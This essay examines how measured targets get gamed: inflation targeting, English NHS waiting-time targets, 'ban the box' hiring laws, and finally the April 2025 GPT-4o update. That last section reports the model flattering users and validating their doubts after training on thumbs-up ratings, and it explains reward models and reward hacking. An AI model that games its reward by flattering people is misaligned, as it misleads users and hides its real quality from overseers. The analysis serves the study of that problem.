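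A target can even become easier to hit when people believe in it. If firms and workers expect 2% inflation, they set prices and wages accordingly, which helps keep inflation near 2%. Policy changes behaviour here, as Lucas argued, but the change helps the Bank.

But the Bank still has to act on a forecast. *Goodhart's Law and Monetary Policy*, from CERF, a forecasting centre at California Lutheran University, points out that interest rates take effect after long and variable delays, so a central bank needs to know where inflation will be in a year or two, which has proved hard to predict. Any relation the Bank uses to forecast inflation may shift, as the M3 equation did. With an inflation target, the Bank can drop a failed indicator without changing its target, but it still has to find a better one.

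Statistical relations can also vanish because policy is working. Friedman compared a good central bank to a thermostat. In a house with a perfect thermostat, the boiler burns more fuel on cold days and the rooms stay at 20 degrees. Someone who studied the records would find no connection between fuel use and indoor temperature, and might conclude that the boiler was useless. Similarly, if the Bank always moved interest rates just enough to keep inflation at 2%, the figures would show no relation between interest rates and inflation.

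People also want monetary policy to support jobs and keep banks safe, not just to keep inflation low, and the inflation index leaves out the prices of houses and shares. Wade blames the inflation target for the lack of proper warning about the boom in asset prices before the financial crisis. In September 2007, when savers queued outside the bank Northern Rock to withdraw their money, inflation was 1.8%.

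## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

Britain's inflation index has worked well as a target, partly because the Bank of England does not compile it. English hospitals in the early 2000s, by contrast, kept the records on which the government judged them. Hardly anyone disputed the aim of shortening waits, since patients waited too long, but critics warned from the start that hospitals would meet the targets and neglect everything else. Some hospitals cheated, but patients also got treatment sooner, and one careful study suggests that fewer of them died.

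### Stars and sanctions

The National Health Service (NHS) treats people without charge and has long rationed planned surgery by making them wait. In the early 1990s some waited more than two years. In 2000 Tony Blair's Labour government announced that the longest permitted wait for admission in England would fall in steps from 18 months to six months by the end of 2005. It also set limits on waits in accident and emergency (A&E) departments and put new pressure on ambulance services to meet an existing time limit.

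The pressure to meet targets came from a published rating of every NHS trust, an organisation that runs hospitals or an ambulance service. In *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, Bevan and Hood (2006) count five sets of ratings between 2001 and July 2005, each giving trusts from zero to three stars. A few key targets counted for most of the rating. Managers could lose their jobs if their trust did badly, and got more freedom from central control if it did well. In a longer article, *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), they call the regime "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet production targets.

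| Limit | What it stood for | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| **Four hours from arriving in A&E to leaving it** | Prompt emergency care | Whether the treatment was right, and how long anyone already past four hours went on waiting |
| **Eight minutes for an ambulance to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies** | Saving lives | What the crew did on arrival, and how late they reached the other 25% |
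| **18 months, falling to six, on the list for admission** | Relief from pain and disability | Who needed treatment soonest, and care after the first treatment |

The stars were meant to rate a whole trust, but they left out most of what doctors do. A hospital could get three stars despite having a dreadful clinical service, or none despite having an excellent one. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relation between a hospital's stars and the quality of its critical care for adults. Officials used waiting times partly because they are easy to count. Judging treatment by death rates would have meant adjusting for how ill each hospital's patients were, and officials had the data to do that for only a few procedures.

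Reported performance improved sharply. In 2002, 23% of A&E patients stayed more than four hours, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did. Some ambulance trusts reached only 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes in 1999–2000, but three years later even the worst trust reached nearly 70%. According to official figures, by March 2003 almost nobody on the waiting list in England had waited more than a year for admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

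### What the inspectors found

Some of these figures were false. The Commission for Health Improvement, which inspected the NHS, found evidence that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Trusts also had a lot of say over which calls the limit covered. Some classed fewer than 10% of emergency calls as life-threatening and others more than 50%, and trusts started the clock at different moments. Critics alleged that some had moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns, where crews could reach more people within eight minutes. This would have made actual response times shorter for people in towns but longer for people in villages.

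The four-hour limit on A&E waits ran from when the patient came through the door, so some hospitals left people in ambulances outside until staff were confident of dealing with them in time. Those ambulances could not answer other calls while they queued. Hospitals also had to find a bed within 12 hours for anyone they admitted as an emergency, and inspectors found hallway trolleys that had been reclassified as beds. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals were bringing in extra staff and cancelling operations while the government was measuring A&E waits. The extra staff presumably helped only the patients who came in during that period.

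Auditors found similar problems with waiting lists for surgery and outpatient appointments. In 2001 the National Audit Office reported that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Some of the staff responsible were juniors following a mistaken procedure, while others seem to have acted deliberately. In 2002 the Audit Commission spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

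In the most serious case, a hospital met its waiting-time limit for new eye patients without falsifying records. It cancelled and delayed follow-up appointments, which no target covered. Over two years, at least 25 patients went blind or lost sight as a result. The limit was meant to get people timely eye care, but it led the hospital to delay care for these patients.

Depending on the study, between 7% and 33% of trusts had gamed a target. Bevan and Hood could not say how common gaming was overall, because nobody audited the figures systematically. They suspected that the government preferred not to look for it. Patient surveys provide a rough check. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts reported dealing with 90% of A&E patients within four hours, but only 69% of the patients surveyed said they had been dealt with in that time. Two years later the official figure was 96% and the patients'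 figure 77%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but it is hard to see why so many would overestimate it. The patients' figure still rose by eight percentage points, so waiting times probably did improve, though by less than hospitals claimed.

### Reading a spike

Auditors cannot watch every ambulance, but they can check the pattern of recorded response times. Nothing about roads or heart attacks changes at eight minutes, so the number of calls should fall gradually as response times rise above the most common ones. Here is an invented example.

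| Response time | Calls expected from a smooth pattern | Calls recorded |
|---|---|---|
| **6 to 7 minutes** | 80 | 80 |
| **7 to 8 minutes** | 70 | 105 |
| **8 to 9 minutes** | 60 | 25 |
| **9 to 10 minutes** | 50 | 50 |

About 35 calls that should have taken between eight and nine minutes appear in the row above. Someone may have altered the times, but the table would look the same if dispatchers had noticed which crews were running late and found them a quicker route. The spike therefore shows that people responded to the threshold, but not how they did so.

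When a patient has been in A&E for three hours and fifty minutes, a doctor may finish treating him, a clerk may later enter a false departure time, or a manager may send him to a ward just to meet the four-hour target. All three add to the spike in recorded departures at four hours, but only the first is clearly good for the patient. Researchers found that departures peaked at four hours, though much less sharply than ambulance response times did at eight minutes.

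Investigators therefore need evidence beyond the pattern in the recorded times, such as whether staff could have met the target honestly. An ambulance crew already on the road can seldom save a minute only on the calls that would otherwise take eight and a half, so a sharp spike just under eight minutes looks suspicious. A&E staff can see the deadline coming for hours, so a spike just before it could more easily reflect faster care.

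The last digits of the recorded times can also help reveal falsification. Waits of 231, 232 or 239 minutes should be about equally common, so a surplus of one digit suggests that someone made up numbers. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, applied this test to A&E records from 2011 to 2013 and concluded that staff had probably miscoded fewer than 1% of them. They also noticed that in 2011–12, 23% of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, risking fines and bad publicity. Hospitals that falsified records freely would probably have altered enough to meet the target. Neither argument rules out careful cheating, but together they suggest that by then the spike mostly reflected real departures.

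The absence of a spike also proves little. The limit on waits for surgery fell every year, so a hospital that let patients pile up just under one year's limit would have had to treat them all in a hurry when the next year's limit took effect.

### England and Scotland

Scotland offered a way to estimate what would have happened to English waits without the regime, and so whether the regime itself shortened them. Until 1999 the same government set health policy for both countries. Scotland's new devolved government then kept a guarantee that nobody would wait more than 12 months, but it did not publish each hospital's waiting times or threaten to dismiss managers.

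Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did ‘targets and terror’ Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, measured how much waits changed in England and Scotland between the late 1990s and 2004, and subtracted the Scottish change from the English one. If waits in both countries would otherwise have followed the same path, the difference is the effect of England's target regime. They estimated that the regime cut the share of people on the waiting list who had waited over six months by about 20%, and the share who had waited over a year by about 60%.

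The official Scottish figures were misleading, even though Scottish hospitals did not face the sanctions for missed targets known in England as "terror". The figures left out patients who had turned down an appointment, patients whom doctors judged a low priority, and patients covered by various other exceptions. In December 2002 nearly 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland, but the published count was under 79,000 and included almost nobody who had waited more than a year. Under the English counting rules, Scotland would have missed its own guarantee. Propper and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the missing patients included, and again with hospital admission records. England did better each time.

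The follow-up study *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) examined how long patients had waited by the time they were treated. It estimated that the regime shortened the average wait by 13 days and the wait that 10% of patients exceeded by 55 days. Patients with the shortest waits may have waited about a day longer. The estimates also imply that much of the gap between England and Scotland opened because waits grew in Scotland, so the 13-day figure depends heavily on the assumption that waits would have grown in England too without the regime. Wales and Northern Ireland also had no such regime and showed trends like Scotland's, which makes this assumption more plausible.

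Planned admissions in England rose by 11% relative to Scotland and emergency admissions did not fall, so English hospitals did not shorten waits by putting fewer people on the list. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points more in England than in Scotland, and deaths after emergency admission for a heart attack fell by 2.1 points more. This is reassuring evidence that the targets did not lead hospitals to neglect patients. But it also suggests that something else was improving in England, such as health spending, which was rising quickly, because limits on waits for planned surgery are unlikely to save people who arrive with a heart attack. Propper and colleagues still found an effect on waits after allowing for spending and staff, although the adjustment made it smaller in the earlier study.

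They also compared English hospitals. Some had a much larger share of patients who would exceed the limit within three months unless treated. For each extra percentage point in that share, an average hospital admitted about 40 more people in the next quarter. It also removed about 14 more people from the list and suspended about eight more, which stopped the count of their waiting time.

Removing people who have died or been treated elsewhere keeps a waiting list accurate. Propper and colleagues thought that most of the extra removals and suspensions were probably of this kind, or too few to affect the overall results. But their evidence on health came from patients whom hospitals had treated, so it would not include anyone taken off a list and never treated.

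### Deaths and the four-hour limit

The four-hour limit was harder to study because it came into force at every public hospital in England and nobody had collected systematic records of A&E waits before 2004. Hospitals at first had to deal with 98% of patients within four hours, then 95% from November 2010. A hospital that missed the target in any week of 2011–12 paid a fine of about $300 for each patient over the limit, more than twice what it earned from an average A&E visit. Computer screens in many departments flagged patients nearing the deadline.

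Gruber and colleagues had no comparison country, so they used the spike in departures to estimate the target's effect. They plotted how many patients left in each ten-minute interval, using records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments. They excluded the period between three hours and six hours forty minutes, where the limit seemed likely to affect departures, and fitted a smooth curve to the rest. They then extended the curve across the gap to estimate when patients would have left if the four-hour limit had not affected them.

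Compared with the curve, more patients left just before four hours and fewer left just after. Within that range, the limit shortened the average stay by 21 minutes. Patients who would have stayed past four hours without the limit, but left before then because of it, left 59 minutes earlier on average.

Estimating the effect on deaths also requires adjusting for how sick the patients are. Patients who need a long time in A&E tend to be sicker, so getting some of them out before the deadline raises the death rate among those who leave before it, even if the limit harms nobody. Suppose that 1,000 patients leave in the hour before the deadline. The smooth pattern suggests that 750 of them would have left then anyway, and that 2.4% of those would die within 30 days. The other 250 would have stayed longer, and 4% of them would die. The expected number of deaths is therefore 18 + 10 = 28. If only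 24 patients die, the estimated effect of the limit is four fewer deaths.

My invented figures are close to the real result. Gruber and colleagues found that deaths within 30 days were 0.4 percentage points lower than expected among patients affected by the limit, a fall of 14%. After a year the fall was only 3.1%, because the effect had faded slightly and many more of these patients had died by then anyway, which made the deaths avoided a smaller share of the total. The version published in an economics journal (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye 2023) gives the same estimates of 21 minutes and 14%.

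The estimate is reliable only if the patients who were moved forward were no healthier than those left behind. If doctors had hurried through people who were going to recover anyway, the limit would appear to save lives even if it did not. The researchers checked this using facts that doctors could not change. The ages of the patients moved forward and the share who came by ambulance were about as expected. Their medical histories were slightly worse, which would, if anything, make the estimate understate the benefit. But the records don't include everything a doctor sees at the bedside.

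The method also assumes that the limit did not affect patients who left within three hours. Gruber and colleagues found no sign that staff delayed these patients to deal with others who were close to four hours. Even so, 14% is a large effect for such modest savings of time, and I trust the direction of the result more than its exact size. The estimate measures the deadline's immediate effect with staff and computers held constant, so it does not cover everything that hospitals changed when the government introduced the limit.

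The same study found what looks like gaming. The limit raised the share of affected patients whom doctors admitted to a ward by 4.6 percentage points, or 12%, but these extra patients received hardly any extra treatment. Doctors seem to have admitted many of them mainly to meet the limit. The admissions raised government payments to hospitals by about 5% per patient over the following 30 days. If the patients whose lives were saved lived only one more year, each year of life cost about $43,000.

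Quicker care seems to explain the fall in deaths better than the extra admissions do, though admissions could also save lives by keeping people under observation. Patients with the most dangerous conditions had the largest cuts in waiting and the largest falls in deaths, but their admissions rose no more than other patients' did. When wards were full, doctors admitted fewer extra patients, but the fall in deaths was about the same. The researchers acknowledged in a summary for VoxEU that these comparisons do not establish cause and effect.

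### Stafford Hospital

An average across 184 departments can hide serious failures in one of them. Between 2005 and 2009 patients at Stafford Hospital lay in soiled sheets, and some went without help to eat or drink. Receptionists with no medical training assessed people arriving in A&E. The barrister Robert Francis led two inquiries into Mid Staffordshire, the trust that ran the hospital. In 2013 he concluded that its failures came partly from putting three goals ahead of acceptable care: meeting national waiting targets, balancing its books and gaining foundation status, which would give it more independence. Helene Donnelly, who had worked as a nurse in A&E, told the public inquiry that staff regularly falsified waiting times to avoid breaching the four-hour limit.

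This is the strongest evidence against the targets, because it connects them with suffering that waiting-time figures would not reveal. No target covered whether nurses washed and fed patients. But Francis also named money and status as causes. The trust had set out to save £10 million in one year and had cut more than 150 posts. Hospitals across England faced the same targets without their care becoming so poor, so the targets alone cannot explain what happened at Stafford.

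The inquiry's findings are also consistent with the study of deaths, because a deadline can save lives on average and still do harm where managers pursue it with too few nurses. Francis thought it unsafe to infer from the statistics how many patients had died needlessly at Stafford, though newspapers often reported a figure of between 400 and 1,200.

### The four-hour limit in 2026

The official standard is still 95%, but the NHS in England has not met it since 2015. Ministers set a lower goal of 78% for March 2026. Hospitals just missed it with 77.1%, their best result since July 2021, according to NHS England's *March was busiest month ever for A&Es amid meningitis outbreak* (2026). The national figure includes walk-in centres for minor injuries, where most people leave quickly, so it makes the major departments look faster than they are.

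Individual hospitals differ widely. The Independent's *NHS hospital performance in England* (2025) reports the first official figures for each hospital, from October 2025. Kingston Hospital in London dealt with 29.0% of its patients within four hours, and Moorfields Eye Hospital dealt with 96.7%. An eye hospital has a much easier job, but Calderdale Royal, a general hospital in Yorkshire, managed 83.1%.

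The most worrying recent figures are for patients who have already waited past the four-hour deadline. The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a record 71,517 patients waited more than 12 hours for a bed after doctors had decided to admit them. In the same month, 72.5% of A&E patients left within four hours. A hospital can raise that percentage by treating someone with a sprained wrist faster, but not by finding a bed for an old man who has been on a trolley since the morning. The figures are consistent with hospitals favouring patients who can still meet the target, but also with a simple shortage of beds, and it is unclear from them how much each contributes.

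In The Independent's *NHS waiting list falls to lowest level in almost three years*, Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health research charity, says that a big part of the recent falls in the waiting list for planned treatment probably did not come from treating more patients. She gives "data cleaning" as an example of another cause, and complains that a lack of openness about it can make the NHS seem to be delivering more care than it is. Hospitals may be right to remove people who no longer need treatment, as they may have been twenty years ago, but outsiders still can't easily check.

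Demand for A&E keeps growing, and more than 2.5 million people went in October 2026, the most in any month so far. The national medical director says in NHS England's *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand* (2026) that the number of patients seen within four hours is high. When more people attend, that number can rise even while the percentage seen within four hours falls.

### Whether to keep a target that people game

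Poor foresight explains only part of what happened. Soviet planners had struggled with gaming for sixty years, and many people predicted it when England introduced the targets, so much of it was foreseen, though not intended. The fall in deaths was probably more of a surprise, since the usual worry had been that rushed doctors would make worse decisions.

Bevan and Hood did not want to abolish the targets, despite the evidence of gaming they had collected. They pointed out that the alternatives, such as detailed orders from the centre or grants for particular activities, also have well-known faults. They proposed that an independent body audit the figures, that inspectors visit hospitals in person, and that managers not know exactly what would be measured or when. Similarly, drivers who know where a speed camera is, but not whether it is switched on, still have a reason to slow down.

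Evidence of gaming is a reason to distrust a reported improvement, but it cannot settle whether the target does more good than harm. Doctors in A&E admitted people to meet the deadline, but the deadline probably also saved lives. Anyone deciding whether to scrap it needs to know how many patients would wait longer without it and how that would affect them. The altered ambulance times could be a reason to have someone else record them, and the lost follow-up appointments could be a reason to count those too.

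## Hiding criminal records from employers: the "ban the box" laws

Some English hospitals cheated to meet their targets, but a rule can also go wrong when it sets no target and everyone obeys it. Many American employers use job application forms with a box to tick if the applicant has a criminal conviction. "Ban the box" laws forbid them to ask at that stage. An employer who complies may still want to avoid people with criminal records, and may then start guessing which applicants have them.

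Hawaii passed the first of these laws in 1998, and by 2019 more than 150 cities and counties and 35 states had adopted one. Most of the early ones applied only to public employers. The laws make employers wait to ask about criminal records. New Jersey lets them check after the first interview, and New York City after a conditional job offer. Supporters expected managers to find it harder to reject someone they had met. They also presented the laws as a way to narrow the racial gap in employment, since Black men are more likely than white men to have a record.

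### Guessing from the group

Economists worried that the laws would encourage statistical discrimination, which means judging a person by the average of his group for lack of information about him. An employer can do this without disliking the group.

Suppose an employer has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 10% of the first group and 30% of the second have criminal records. He calls back only applicants who are at least 80% likely to have no record. When he can see the records, he calls the 90 people in the first group and the 70 in the second who have none. When he can't see them, he knows only that each applicant in the first group is 90% likely to have no record and each applicant in the second is 70% likely, so he calls everyone in the first group and no one in the second.

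When the records are hidden, ten people with records get a call they wouldn't have gotten otherwise, all of them in the first group. But 70 people in the second group who have no record lose their calls. The 30 people in the second group with records get no call either way.

The result depends heavily on how cautious the employer is:

| | Calls to the first group | Calls to the second group |
|---|---|---|
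| **Records visible** | 90 | 70 |
| **Records hidden, employer wants 65% certainty** | 100 | 100 |
| **Records hidden, employer wants 80% certainty** | 100 | 0 |
| **Records hidden, employer wants 95% certainty** | 0 | 0 |

The 65% employer behaves as supporters of the laws hoped, and the 80% employer behaves as critics feared. Which kind is more common is an empirical question. Employers' beliefs also matter. If only 15% of the second group had records but the 80% employer thought the figure was 30%, he would still call none of them.

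This is illegal in the United States, where federal law forbids racial discrimination in hiring even when the generalisation behind it is true on average. But the ban is hard to enforce, partly because rejected applicants seldom learn who was called back instead.

### Fifteen thousand invented applicants

In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) tested how employers react by sending them about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men. They sent some before the laws in New Jersey and New York City took effect in 2015 and some after, to employers in both places. The applications went out in pairs, one from a man with a distinctly white name and one from a man with a distinctly Black name. The men were 21 or 22 and wanted entry-level jobs, mostly in restaurant and shop chains. The researchers randomly chose which men had a conviction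 for a felony (a serious crime). Their working paper, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (2016), describes the design in detail.

Some employers had never asked about criminal records, so the laws changed nothing for them. Agan and Starr compared how the racial gap in callbacks changed at these companies and at those that had to remove the box, much as the research on hospital waits compared Scotland with England.

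Employers that asked about criminal records called back 8.2% of men with a conviction and 13.4% of men without one. Before the laws, white applicants to these companies received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants, and afterwards they received 43% more. Black men without records lost callbacks, and white men with records gained them. The pattern resembles the 80% employer's, but real employers still called many Black applicants, so few can have used such a crude cut-off.

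The 7% gap understates Black applicants' disadvantage before the laws, because it compares men with the same records, and a larger share of Black men have convictions. Agan and Starr cite an estimate that 25% of Black Americans and 6% of other Americans have a felony conviction. If employers ignored race and called back 13.4% of people without convictions and 8.2% of people with them, they would call back 12.1% of Black applicants and 13.1% of others. So hiding records could have narrowed the gap by about one percentage point if employers had not started guessing who had a record. In the experiment, the gap between similar applicants widened by about four points. For the two effects to cancel out, the groups' conviction rates would have to differ by 77 percentage points, far more than any estimate.

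Agan and Starr concluded that employers were probably relying on an exaggerated idea of how much more often Black applicants have convictions. Their evidence on callbacks is strong because they controlled everything employers could see about each applicant. But they could not assign the box to employers at random, they tested two places and mainly one type of employer, and they could not study what happened after a callback because the applicants were invented men.

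### Real jobs, and two surveys that disagree

Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, asked whether the laws affected employment itself. They used data from 2004 to 2014 from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of about 60,000 households. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, because that group includes many people who have recently left prison. They compared changes in employment in places that adopted a law with those in places that had not, allowing for the trend in each area.

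After a law took effect, the share of Black men in this group with a job fell by 3.4 percentage points (5.1%), from about 67% to about 63%. For Hispanic men the fall was 2.3 points, but that estimate is less certain. Employment among young white men did not change overall, though it rose by 3.7 points where the law also covered at least some private firms. Among Black men aged 35 to 64 without a degree, employment rose by 2.8 points. Doleac and Hansen took this to suggest that employers were using youth as well as race to guess who had recently been in prison, since employers who simply disliked Black applicants would have had no reason to prefer older ones.

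Research on other kinds of information also supports the mechanism. Doleac and Hansen cite a study in which employers' drug tests raised Black employment by 7% to 30%, apparently because the tests let men who did not use drugs prove it. In another, bans on credit checks reduced Black job-seekers' chances of finding work by 7% to 16%.

Still, the 3.4-point estimate is hard to reconcile with the laws' limited coverage. By the end of 2014 only 13% of metropolitan areas had a law that covered any private firms, yet by Doleac and Hansen's estimates no more than a third of the lost jobs were in the public sector. They suggest that private firms copied the practice, as Walmart and Target did, and that some applicants wasted time pursuing government jobs. Both explanations are plausible, but most of the measured harm would still be in jobs that most of the laws did not cover.

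Doleac and Hansen got a different result from the American Community Survey, which is much larger but reports only annually. The effects they found were small and could have been due to chance. Using only the years from 2008, they found a fall of 1.3 points for young Black men, which was on the border of statistical significance. They trusted this survey less because it changed its employment question in 2008 and because annual figures blur when a law took effect.

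Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, repeated the analysis after correcting errors in how the original data recorded the laws. The monthly survey still showed about the same harm, but the annual survey now showed no detectable effect, and the two results differed by more than chance would explain. Neither the make-up of the samples nor the weights used to make them representative explained the difference, and there was only limited evidence that the contrast between monthly and annual data did. The null result does not prove that the effect is zero, but the annual survey is larger and should have been better able to detect an effect of about the size that the monthly survey showed. Doleac and Hansen do not seem to have published a reply.

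Other researchers have found benefits. Daniel Shoag and Stan Veuger compared neighbourhoods with high and low crime rates, assuming that more people in high-crime neighbourhoods have records. They found that employment rose in the high-crime neighbourhoods after cities banned the box. They also found gains for Black men in the annual survey. Doleac and Hansen objected that different people may have moved into the high-crime neighbourhoods, and that Shoag and Veuger had not separated young men without degrees from everyone else.

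Neither of these comparisons could identify who had a record. One study that could do so used a long-running survey of Americans born in the early 1980s. It found that the laws raised the chance of public employment for people with convictions by about 30% on average, and it found no sign that young, low-skilled minority men were harmed. A study of Seattle's law, which also covered private employers, found little effect on the employment of people with records, possibly because they were already applying mainly for jobs that did not require a clean record.

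The longest national comparison, Kaestner and Wang's *Ban-the-Box Laws* (2024), followed men with little education from 2004 to 2019 and found no systematic link between any type of ban the box law and employment for men of any age or race. They add that earlier findings of harm or benefit do not seem to hold for the later years, when more places had laws and more of the laws covered private firms. They speculate that the laws are hard to enforce and that many employers were already willing to hire people with records. The second suggestion fits badly with the experiment in New Jersey and New York, where a conviction cut a man's chance of a callback by more than a third.

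As of 2026, there is good evidence that the laws in New Jersey and New York City widened the racial gap in callbacks at the chains that Agan and Starr tested. In that respect the laws backfired, though they did modestly help people with records. The more alarming claim, that ban the box laws put many young Black men out of work, depends mainly on one survey, and a larger survey does not support it.

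### Why callbacks and jobs can differ

An applicant needs only one job. If employers answer 12% of his applications, he can expect a call after about eight, and if they answer 9%, after about eleven. The lower rate may delay his finding work by a few weeks, which is a real loss, but a survey that asks whether he worked last week will often record the same answer either way. He may also end up with an employer that never asked about records, or one too small for the law to cover.

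Extra callbacks also may not lead to jobs. A white man with a conviction may get an interview because the employer doesn't know about it, and then lose the job when the employer runs a check. Supporters hoped that meeting him would change the employer's mind. In *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found that the share of people with records who got through the final background check did not change after two ban the box policies took effect. This is some evidence against the idea that meeting applicants changes employers' minds, although more people with records could still be hired if more of them reached the final check.

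The studies also cover different laws. Agan and Starr tested private employers that the law covered directly, while most of the laws in Doleac and Hansen's data applied only to government employers. Real job-seekers, unlike invented ones, can also change where they apply. If a ban encourages men with records to apply to employers that will eventually reject them, they may get more callbacks but less work.

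### Who could have known

Supporters of the laws had good evidence that employers turned away people who ticked the box. They inferred that without the box, employers would give those people a chance. The Lucas critique applies because the employers' behaviour depended on the information they got from the form, and the law changed the form.

Economists had described statistical discrimination in the early 1970s, a quarter of a century before Hawaii's law. Holzer, Raphael and Stoll (2006) connected it with criminal records in *Perceived Criminality, Criminal Background Checks, and the Racial Hiring Practices of Employers*, using a survey of employers in Atlanta, Boston, Detroit and Los Angeles in the early 1990s. More than 60% of the employers said they would probably or definitely not hire someone with a record, but about half never checked. Those who did check were more likely to hire Black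 workers, especially men. The link was stronger among employers who said they were reluctant to hire people with records, as would be expected if those who did not check were guessing from race.

This was a reason to worry about banning the box, but not proof that a ban would do harm. Firms that check records may differ from other firms in many ways, and a firm that never checks is in a different position from one that has to wait. In a 2002 version of the paper, Holzer and colleagues had explained that theory alone could not predict the overall effect of checks on Black applicants, because checks exclude those who have records and protect those who do not, and either effect could be larger. Later evidence was mixed. Agan and Starr cite a study in which online criminal records databases seemed to help young Black men without records but to reduce employment among young Black men as a whole.

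Michael Stoll, one of the three authors, wrote about ban the box itself in 2009, five years before New Jersey passed its law. In a passage that Doleac and Hansen quote, he warned that the bans were likely to have "large negative impacts" on minority men without records, especially Black men. Jennifer Doleac recalls in the University of Virginia's *Unintended Consequences* that her first thought when she heard of the policy was "This is going to backfire." She said this after she had her results, so it is much weaker evidence of foresight than Stoll's warning.

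Hawaii's legislators in 1998 could therefore fairly say that nobody could have known, because they had a theory to consult but hardly any measurements. That is a poor defence for New Jersey's legislators in 2014, who had either not heard the warning or given it little weight. The economists who measured the law's effects did not investigate which.

A legislator who knew of Stoll's warning could still have had decent reasons to vote for the law. The warning was a forecast, while people with records were already visibly losing jobs, and federal law prohibited the response he feared. If she voted for it knowing this, she anticipated the wider gap in callbacks but did not intend it. If she had never heard of the warning, her foresight failed, and she needed advice from someone who had read the existing research, not more research.

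She also might not have gotten the right answer. Stoll seems to have been right about callbacks, but seventeen years later it is still unclear whether he was right about jobs.

Some defenders of the laws think critics blame the wrong people. In *Racial Profiling in Hiring*, the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for the laws, replied to the two best-known studies that the fault lay with employers who profile applicants by race. The law professor Noah Zatz agrees, arguing in *Ban the Box and Perverse Consequences, Part I* that the objection misplaces the blame even if the findings are correct. They are right about blame, because it is the employer, not the legislator, who breaks the law when Black applicants are turned away on a guess that they have criminal records. But someone choosing between rules has to consider everything employers will do in response, including things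 that are illegal.

Agan and Starr similarly suggest, in a summary of their own work, combining the laws with larger tax credits for employers who hire people with records, or with better enforcement of the rules against discrimination, which has always been difficult. A credit would give employers less reason to guess who has a record.

Legislators could also have waited for a test. Agan and Starr tested New Jersey's law on real employers in less than five months, sending their applications there between the end of January and the middle of June 2015. Such an experiment needs at least one place that is about to adopt the rule, but legislators elsewhere can wait for the result.

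## A chatbot trained on its users' approval: GPT-4o in 2025

"Ban the box" laws depended on employers, who had interests of their own. The mathematician Norbert Wiener saw a danger even in a machine that pursues only the purpose its makers give it. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he imagined a machine that plays war games under rules for victory that do not match what people want for their country. It might win on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart". He also recalled the sorcerer's apprentice, who makes a broom carry water and nearly drowns because he cannot stop it. Wiener thought that before people start a machine that works too fast for them to interrupt, they should be sure its purpose is the one they really want.

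The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar point with King Midas in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Midas asks for everything he touches to turn to gold, then finds that he can no longer eat. He stated his wish clearly but did not think about eating, much as Wittgenstein's speaker did not think of dice. Russell proposes building machines that start out unsure what people want and learn it from how people behave. This works only as far as behaviour shows what people want, and clicks on a thumbs-up button are among the easiest kinds of behaviour for a company to collect.

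To build a chatbot, developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and then train it on examples of good answers. In a further stage, called reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, each answer gets a score, and a program adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so developers often ask them to compare a smaller number in pairs. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which answer a person would prefer, and its prediction serves as the score. The score stands in for human judgement, and training turns this measure into a target. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this as compression, because truthfulness, tone and safety all have to fit into one number, and a valid proof and a made-up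 one may get the same score.

### The update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used through its chatbot, ChatGPT. By the 27th the company could see something was wrong. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree with users "sycophancy".

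OpenAI scores answers with several signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

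Suppose, for example, that each answer gets two scores between 0 and 1, one from the main signal and one from users' ratings, and that its total score is a weighted average of the two.

| | Main signal | Users' ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frank answer** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| **Flattering answer** | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

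Training makes frank answers more common at the lower weight and flattering answers more common at the higher one, even though nobody has decided that flattery is good.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's post does not describe repeating the training without the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the flattery the ratings caused.

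OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The results of its standard tests, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding and conversation, generally looked good. The company also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing how the two versions did, and those users seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because it gave the good results more weight than the testers' unease.

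The A/B test was unlikely to give much warning because it relied on users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they used the chatbot, which was roughly what the new training signal rewarded. Patient surveys were a useful check on English hospitals because the hospitals did not produce them. The A/B test lacked that independence, since both it and the training signal were based on users' immediate reactions.

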